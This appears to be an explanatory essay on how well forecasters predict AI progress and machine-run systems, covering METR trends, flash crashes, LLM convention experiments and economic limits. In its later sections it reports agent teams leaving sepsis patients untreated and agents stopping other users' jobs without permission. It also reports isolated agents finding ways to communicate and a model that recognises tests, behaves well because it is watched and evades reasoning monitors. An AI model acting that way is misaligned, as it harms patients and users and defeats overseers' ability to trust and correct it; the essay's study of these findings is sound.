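Todd gave two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the earlier trend. He often forecast something halfway between, but progress stayed fast. He had also misread how scores rise on a hard test. A model that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled its score, and another doubling would take a model from 10 percent to 20, not 12.

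Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now.

### One big error or the wrong method?

Forecasting experts gave Alexander two explanations for this record. Some think nothing unusual has happened. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because AI's abilities tend to improve together, one misjudgement about the pace of progress produces dozens of misses. On this view, the errors should even out in time. Others think the usual method, which starts from a base rate and adjusts a little, does worse on AI than reasoning from a big idea. The big idea here would be scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers use more computing power and data.

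The experts who blame a single error are right that the length of Todd's list proves little, because each extra question adds little information when its answer is closely linked to the other answers.

But forecasters have had several chances to correct a single error. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and again in 2023. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If a forecaster's errors are independent from year to year, and their median is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of it being too low five years running is only 1 in 32.

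Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of more scrutiny. That was a reasonable guess about how people in companies behave, but it made their forecasts worse.

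Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an earlier survey of experts about 32 AI milestones and judged the experts "just right" overall. A general tendency to underestimate AI would not produce these results.

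The Millennium Problems show how a base rate can mislead. When the forecasters gave their 5 percent, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, or about 4 percent a year. The forecasters may have reached their figure another way, but it is close to this base rate. The rate reflects how quickly human mathematicians solve such problems, so it was little help in predicting a year when AI was doing much of the work. AI's steeply rising scores on hard mathematics were a better guide, though Todd knew about them and still gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

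The method seems to be at least partly to blame for the poor forecasts on benchmarks and mathematics. The base rate that failed came from people's record. Forecasters can still use past data by looking at the trend in the machines' own record.

### A trend line that worked

The best-known of these trends comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes METR's original study of March 2025, which used 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months and was 59 minutes for the most recent model.

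Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If we start from 59 minutes and extend the original trend for 20 months, we get

$$59 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

which is too low by a factor of nearly four. Someone who expected no change would have been too low by a factor of 27. The original study had also noticed that in 2024 the time horizon was doubling every three months. Extending that faster trend would have given about 100 hours, which is nearly four times too high. (METR has since moved to new and harder tasks, so all these comparisons are rough.)

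The time horizon kept growing exponentially, but at a faster rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, so the doubling time fell from about 7.6 months to 3.6. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when a training method called reinforcement learning would already be using a large share of companies' computing power. In November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

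METR originally projected that sometime between late 2028 and early 2031, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a month. At the current rate, they would reach that point in about September 2027. The trend was useful for predicting models' abilities a year or two ahead, but nobody could have predicted the 2024 change from the earlier data.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's measurements to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. One plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So we can be more confident about how fast the horizon is growing than about what it is today.

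### When AI helps to set the pace

A newer change in the trend may have a different kind of cause, the use of AI in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Outsiders can't check this figure properly, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report.

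The speed-up surprised experts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If METR is right, AI already does part of the work that determines how fast AI improves. A trend fitted to years when people did that work would then underestimate the pace of progress, for the reason Yudkowsky gave when he objected to Kurzweil's chart of chip speeds. This is the closest the record comes to a forecast failing because machines had taken over from people, but it is a single case in one company, where people still choose the goals.

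### Forecasts that ran too fast

Many predictions about AI have been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
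- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one successful prediction was of the olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. Highly publicized predictions are a biased sample, so we can't use the site to estimate how often forecasters in general predict events too early. Some of the misses may also have been small. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

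*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, also predicted somewhat faster change than has occurred. According to Todd, the actual pace has been 70 to 90 percent of what it described. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than extensions of METR's trend would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either that trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam blames the tests, which favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check.

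This may explain why forecasts of AI miss in both directions. People have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly it would change hospitals or offices, where people have to trust it and reorganise their work around it. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on customers but still grew faster than superforecasters expected. If the explanation is broadly right, though, some of today's forecasts depend on people being slow to adopt AI, and they could become too cautious once machines also make the decisions about adoption.

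### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters now expect AI to advance sooner than they used to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months before. Asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

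Other milestones may have arrived much earlier than forecasters expected. In a survey that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on one forecasting benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI has already matched superforecasters.

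The 2022 tournament gives almost no indication of whose long-range views deserve more trust, because people who did better on its short-term questions held much the same views about the risks of the coming century as people who did worse. More of its questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

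## What is seen where machines already make most decisions

Machines already make nearly all the decisions in a few small settings. Some stock trades finish before a person could notice them, and in some experiments AI agents (language models that can act as well as write) interact only with one another. Unlike forecasts about AI's arrival, these settings let us observe, at least on a small scale, which patterns survive once machines are in charge.

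### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered in well under an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points but ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities, traced the flash crash to one investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. These contracts are bets on the future level of a large share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor left the sale to an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time had passed.

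This rule limits the algorithm's selling when few others are trading, but heavy trading doesn't always mean that there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, which at 9 percent of volume implies total trading of around 42,000 contracts a minute. The price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

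Anyone who knew the algorithm's rule and the latest trading volume could have calculated how much it would sell in the next minute. Predicting the crash would have required knowing how all the other programs would respond, and nobody could see them all. But a much cruder forecast made that morning, that the Dow would finish within 5 percent of where it started, would have been right.

### Price jumps faster than human reaction

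People were still trading during the 2010 crash. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for jumps that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, to see what markets do when people can't take part. To count as a crash, a share's price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up, and fall by more than 0.8 percent. A spike was the same in the other direction. They found 18,520 of these jumps, or a dozen or more per trading day across the whole market.

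Over longer periods, the sizes of price movements roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes a movement rarer by the same factor:

$$P(\text{size} > x) \propto x^{-k}$$

If $k$ is 3, doubling the size makes a movement eight times rarer. A forecaster who counts 800 movements of more than 1 percent can then expect about 100 of more than 2 percent and 12 or 13 of more than 4 percent. Forecasters can therefore estimate the risk of rare, large movements from common, small ones.

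A power law closely fitted the price jumps that lasted more than a second. Johnson and colleagues found that the fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. These times are close to the limits of human reaction. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it. The researchers conclude that people and machines set prices together over longer timescales than this, and that machines set them alone over shorter ones.

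Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model in which $N$ traders choose among $2^{m+1}$ strategies, where $m$ is the number of recent price movements each strategy uses. Programs that act within milliseconds must be simple, so $m$ is small and many traders use the same strategy at once. The typical size of a price swing grows with $\sqrt{N}$ when strategies outnumber traders, but with $N$ when traders outnumber strategies. For 10,000 traders, the paper's formulas give a typical swing of about 96 units with 131,072 strategies and at least 1,440 with 16. Traders who crowd into one strategy affect the total much as correlated copies of one program would.

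In this model, a crash is easy to predict just before it happens, because so many traders are about to do the same thing. Someone who could see every trader's strategy could foresee the crash and even prevent it by adding a few traders with the right strategies, but firms in a real market keep their strategies secret.

The data fit this account, but they don't establish that machines reacting to machines caused the jumps. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60 percent of mini flash crashes, a single order to buy or sell caused the largest part of the price change. One big order, whether from a person or a program, can move a price very quickly if few people are offering to trade. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that testing them might require data on who made each trade.

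Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared the fast jumps across different years and found a general pattern in how they unfold. The supply of willing buyers and sellers mattered most throughout, while the rate of recovery varied with market sentiment. So even if the old power law fails below a second, forecasters can learn new statistics for that range, and this is unusually easy because the market produces thousands of cases a year.

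### Conventions among language models

Trading programs are simple and have narrow aims. Language models are closer to the kind of mind that might one day run companies or governments, and researchers can have groups of them interact with no people involved.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two agents met at random and each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. They ran the game up to 40 times with each of four models.

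With three of the models, every group settled on a single name by about round 15. The fourth and least advanced model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, at about the same speed. A mathematical model of the game, supported by earlier experiments with people, described the process well. A forecaster who knew only the research on people would therefore have correctly predicted that a convention would form and roughly how fast.

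The same forecaster would have done worse at predicting which name would win. In theory, each of the ten letters had a 10 percent chance, but every model favoured some letters over others. Even models that had shown no preference when Ashery and colleagues asked them to choose a letter before interacting with others did so.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Over 10,000 trials, one model chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first meeting, consistent with no preference. Its choices were still evenly split in the second meeting, but by the third it chose M 56.3 percent of the time. The next table, rearranged from the study's figures, shows how readily an agent went along with its latest partner.

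| The agent's first two meetings | Chooses M if its latest partner chose M | Chooses Q if its latest partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| No match, then no match | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| No match, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| A match, then no match | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A match, then a match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

In every row, the agent is more likely to follow a partner who chose M than one who chose the alternative, especially after two failures. The eight situations are about equally likely, and the chance of choosing M averages 56.3 percent across them. Each meeting then makes M more common, so agents encounter it more often, and the group usually settles on it.

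Ashery and colleagues concluded that a group's bias isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents. That is true if the agents have no memories. But the table describes how one agent responds to a given memory, and a researcher could collect the same data by testing a single copy with made-up histories. The forecast based on isolated agents failed because they were tested without memories.

The study also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. In a similar experiment with people, it took about 25 percent of the group. With language models, it took from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the weaker name with no stubborn agents. A forecaster who applied the human figure would have guessed far too high for some groups and far too low for others.

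Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had read about such experiments. Ashery and colleagues disputed this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). If the critics are right, the agreement with human research is weaker evidence about minds that don't learn from human writing. The tipping points would still be hard to explain as repetition, since they look so unlike the human ones.

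### Teams of agents

Choosing letters is a very simple task. Two studies from late 2026 gave agents tasks more like office work and compared groups of agents with a single agent.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose whether to exceed the budget or send patients with sepsis home untreated.

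Each model did the task alone, and then as a team of one manager and eight programmers. A second task, recommending news articles, set the number of views against the amount of misinformation. This is how much lower the teams scored on safety, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
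| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The gap was in the same direction every time, but its size was unpredictable. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a single agent, or testing its team on a different task, would not have revealed how the team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in people who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The explanation held up less well on the news task. The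 evidence is also weakened because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

Someone who knew the psychology of bystanders could have guessed that the teams would do worse. Ordinary management advice was a less reliable guide, since having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat often failed to help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best.

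The agents in that study shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users competed for limited resources such as computing time or slots in a doctor's calendar. The study ran 77 scenarios with five models from three companies. In all four types of scenario, teams did worse overall than a single agent that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the single agent 64 percent.

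Agents in larger teams were also more passive. In teams of four, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10 percent in teams of 16. The larger teams therefore had fewer active agents even in total, averaging about 1.6 compared with 2.6.

Beyond this, it mattered a great deal which model was in use. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. It also mattered what the agents could do. In the clinic scenarios, letting Opus 5 agents send messages to one another lowered their success rate from 81 to 70 percent. (They could still share information through patients' notes.)

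A small change in instructions had an even larger effect. Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded 70.5 percent of the time at first, and 95.3 percent after Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish booking before ending the call. A forecaster who kept using the old base rate would have an expected Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.045 for one who used the new rate.

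The Lucas critique applies here, with a much larger effect than Rudebusch found in a simulated economy, because the agents read their new instructions and followed them at once. If machine decision-makers generally behave this way, accurate base rates for their behavior could become useless within a day, and a forecaster would need to know when somebody had edited the instructions.

Unplanned coordination has also happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR and Redwood Research (2026).

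### Minds that can be copied and rerun

Forecasters can ask a language model the same question 10,000 times, as Ashery and colleagues did, and unlike a person, it won't remember having answered before. That many answers give the model's probability of choosing M to within about one percentage point. Forecasters can also change one detail and ask again.

Testing a single agent works best when the forecaster knows which situations it will face. With two letters and five remembered meetings, an agent in the naming game can have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different full memories, and a researcher could test them all. With ten letters, there are $100^5$, or ten billion. Running the whole group many times then works better, but it requires the right model, the right instructions and a good copy of the surroundings.

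Tests can also predict how often a model will succeed. METR's time horizon gives a rough forecast for tasks like those in the test, but Naam's company data suggest that anyone who used it to predict success at everyday work would be overconfident.

Rare behaviour is harder to predict. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability $p$ each time, and $n$ independent tests turn up no cases. The highest value of $p$ that still gives this result a 5 percent chance is

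$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 3,000 incidents in 10 million uses. It would take about 30 million such tests to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

A model's behaviour in tests may not resemble its behaviour in real use if it can tell the two apart. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google DeepMind's safety report on its model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessor did, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. In one example, the model reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) because it would end up as a famous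 case of deceptive AI in a research paper. That is a reason to behave well when researchers are watching, so it gives a forecaster little idea of what the model would do if it thought they weren't.

Researchers found this example by reading the model's written reasoning, another advantage they don't have with people. But Mowshowitz adds that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

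Forecasters can probably predict a model more easily than a person when they can rerun it on a familiar task under fixed instructions. The advantage shrinks when the task is new, when agents interact, or when a company replaces the model after a few months. People change slowly, and forecasters have centuries of evidence about them. The advantage also depends on access to the model. A company can rerun its own model as often as it likes, but a rival government is unlikely to share the system that plans its diplomacy.

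### How much AI decides in late 2026

People set the goals and wrote the rules in all of these settings. An investor decided to sell the contracts in 2010, and the exchange decided in advance when trading should pause. Researchers chose the points in the naming game and the budget in the hospital. The results therefore can't show how predictable a market or a team would be if machines chose the goals and could rewrite the rules. Some of the stability at longer timescales may exist only because people can still step in.

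Machines have taken over most of the work in software development, among other fields, though their measured share depends on what one counts. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in 2024, 50 percent in the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026. By October, Google's chief executive considered the figure meaningless because AI influenced all the code the company touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

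AI writes most lines of code, but the share of decisions it makes alone is far lower. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In September, engineers handed 11.9 percent of code changes entirely to AI agents, up from 7.5 percent in April. The rest needed a human contribution, and people checked every change before release. People also remained central to choosing research directions and designing experiments.

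Two measurements are too few to predict when agents will handle half of all changes by themselves. They will reach half in about the spring of 2030 if their share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month.

Google DeepMind's report found no significant speed-up in its AI research overall. The company's internal index of model quality had risen about 30 percent faster since April than before, but the difference could have been chance. By late November, the head of the company, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more confident. In an interview, he credited AI's help in building new models for the recent leap in their abilities, and said that people would continue to oversee the process (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

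In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Google's figures fit this view so far, since machines took over writing code within about two years while people kept the job of approving it. If the same thing happens in hospitals, courts and ministries, patterns in human behaviour will remain useful to forecasters for some time after machines do most of the work there. Forecasters could still use records of how long a regulator takes to approve something or how often a board rejects a proposal.

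However, those rates could change before people formally give up control. If an official receives ten times as many proposals from machines and has no more time to read them, the official may start approving nearly all of them. The approval rate would then reflect the quality of the machines' proposals and the official's workload, even though a person still signed every one.

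## Forecasts built on physical limits, economics and selection

Machines need energy, compete for scarce resources, and differ in how fast they spread. These facts don't depend on human psychology, so forecasters could still reason from them even if every base rate drawn from human decisions became useless. Methods that start from these facts have the best chance of still working once machines run most of the world.

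### What physics rules out

In the 1998 debate, Nielsen suggested starting with what no agent can do, however clever, and gave the speed of light as one example of a limit. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and there is no evidence that either is possible. Mars is always at least about three light-minutes away, so nothing on Earth can learn of an event there in less than about three minutes. A mind that runs a million times faster than a person's would do nearly six years of thinking in that time. Fast minds that need to react quickly would therefore have to be close to whatever they control.

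Nielsen also noted that in 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So forecasters may be able to rule out more futures later even if nobody discovers new physics.

That limit could also make forecasting harder. If an agent's decisions depended on such quantum states, nobody could copy the agent and rerun it, as researchers do with language models. In a post to the Extropians list, *Re: The Singularity*, Nielsen added that probably no ordinary computer that fits in our universe could simulate even a modest quantum computer. But he agreed with Hanson that the debate was about a different kind of incomprehensibility.

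Energy use shows what a physical limit can and can't tell a forecaster. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{174{,}000}{20} \approx 13.1$$

The next table shows how long that would take at different growth rates. The last column gives the time to reach the Sun's whole output, about 44 doublings away.

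| Growth in energy use | Time per doubling | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 23.4 years | 307 | 1,034 |
| 10 percent a year | 7.3 years | 95 | 321 |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 13 | 44 |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Errors in the growth rate matter far more than errors in the ceiling. Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight back into space, but subtracting that part brings the ceiling only half a doubling closer. Changing the growth rate from the one in the first row to the one in the last moves the date when energy use matches the sunlight reaching Earth from the 2330s to about the start of 2028.

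Nuclear power could let energy use on Earth exceed the supply of sunlight, but nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If Earth had to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and the atmosphere trapped the same share of it, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to about 70 °C. People couldn't live in that heat, but some machines could, so the practical limit on energy use depends partly on whether people or machines are in charge.

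Leaving Earth would only postpone the end of exponential growth. An economy that spreads outward at the speed of light for $t$ years reaches a volume proportional to $t^3$, which grows at a yearly rate of

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The volume of space within the agents' reach grows by 3 percent a year after a century of expansion, and by 0.3 percent a year after a thousand years. If energy sources are spread fairly evenly through space, and the agents already use everything within reach, their energy supply can't grow any faster than that.

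Some limits apply only under certain conditions. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the sunlight reaching Earth could power about $6 \times 10^{37}$ erasures a second. But a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this energy use, so the figure doesn't limit how much thinking sunlight could support.

Physical limits rule out some futures but don't show which of the others is likely. A forecaster can be almost certain that solar power on Earth won't exceed 174,000 terawatts in 2040 and still have no idea whether total energy use will be 10 terawatts or 10,000. Physical quantities are still good subjects for forecasting questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could bring so many new kinds of product that national output becomes ambiguous, while physical growth would be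 easier to measure.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Nielsen's list also included problems that computers can't solve efficiently. One is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that the number of steps a conventional computer needs grows exponentially in the worst case, and greater intelligence can't change that.

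Many other supposed limits are conjectures, and one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was recently refuted. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false can satisfy a long list of conditions with three variables each. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to prove that other problems are hard. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster method, and the proof passed a check in Lean, so anyone who had treated the hypothesis as a limit on superhuman minds was wrong.

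In practice, the old forecast was close to correct. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the new method takes time that scales roughly like

$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for $n$ variables. With 10,000 variables, this comes to about $10^{1{,}400}$ steps. By one estimate, the observable universe has enough energy for about $10^{120}$ operations over its whole life. Even if the constants missing from the formula made the exponent ten times smaller, the worst cases would still be out of reach by this method.

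AI has also added to the list of proved limits. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. The determinant, a closely related quantity, can be computed efficiently, but Claude proved that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. The more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open.

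In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed proposals for avoiding such limits with unusual physics, from soap bubbles to time travel, and believed that none would work for the hardest problems in NP.

Even a proved limit can mislead a forecaster, because it usually describes the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is among the hardest in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter than his, which was 855,597 units long. The proof that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one processor, but a delivery company could have used the route without it.

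An essay quoted by the writer Gwern made this mistake about AI. It argued that runaway progress was unlikely because real problems, such as protein folding, get harder very quickly as they grow. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of most proteins well enough to be useful. Problems in nature usually aren't the worst case, and an approximate answer is often enough.

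### Economics without human psychology

Physics doesn't determine the rate of growth, but economists have theories about it. Some economic results don't depend on psychology. Suppose thousands of agents each have $100 and divide it at random between grain and everything else. If grain costs $10 a sack, an agent can buy up to ten sacks and buys five on average. If the price rises to $20, the average falls to two and a half. Even when they choose at random, people or machines with limited budgets will buy less on average when the price goes up.

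Other results also depend on what the agents are like. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that technology sets the demand for investment while human nature sets the supply. In the slow growth we are used to, investment returns depend on how much return people require to delay spending.

Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year. If its owners spend 70 percent of those earnings, their wealth grows by 3 percent a year, but if they spend nothing, it grows by 10 percent. If energy use grew as fast as wealth, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth more than 200 years sooner with the more patient owners. Economists can measure how patient people are, but they have no such data on minds that don't exist yet.

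Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be applied to any agents with consistent aims. But it often allows several outcomes. Imagine two firms that could share a profit of $10 a month by keeping prices high. Either could undercut the other and take the whole $10 once, but this would start a price war that left both with nothing from then on. If a firm values a dollar next month at $\delta$ dollars today, keeping prices high is worth more when

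$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} > 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta > \frac{1}{2}$$

Patient machines could therefore keep prices high indefinitely. But a permanent price war is also an equilibrium, meaning neither firm could gain by changing its behaviour alone, so a forecaster can't tell from the theory which to expect. Both results assume stable rules, so the calculation no longer applies if a third firm can enter the market or one firm can seize the other's factory.

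### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to forecast a machine-run world from standard theory. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. This emulation, or "em", thinks like the person scanned but can be copied like software. He takes the simplest version of this world as a baseline and works out what existing theories imply about it. His topics include cooling systems, job training, city sizes, retirement and mating, according to MIT IDE's *qa with robin hanson life in the age of robots*.

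A main prediction is that wages will fall to roughly the cost of the hardware that runs an em. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work is worth $10 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition among the copies pushes pay down to about $1. This is Malthus's argument about people and food, applied to software, which anyone can copy much faster than people can raise children.

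Hanson had reached a similar result with a growth model in an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, wages rise at first as computers improve, because machines do a few jobs and make the remaining workers more productive. Once machines can do most jobs, wages may fall as fast as the price of computers.

*The Age of Em* also predicts that the economy will double every month or so. The argument rests partly on extending the growth modes Hanson found in history, and partly on 3D printers that can make half of their own components in about three days. Such a printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took just as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. If energy use also doubled every month, after 13 months it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth, so the economy would soon have to slow down, leave Earth, or find ways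 to grow without using more energy.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with most of the book but accepted the argument about wages. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he wrote that Malthus's model had failed for centuries but would work once minds could be copied like software. This prediction relies less on psychology than any other in the book, since it requires only cheap copying and competition. It would still fail if a law limited copying, or if the owners of ems agreed to keep prices high.

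In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects mostly to predictions that need more than this. Hanson often argues that ems will behave in some way because people do, but his book also says that only a small, hand-picked group will be copied. Caplan thinks employers would pick the most docile workaholics they could find, who would not behave like people in general. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he pointed out that no standard theory predicts who gets copied. He thought that if he was right about the docile workers, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong.

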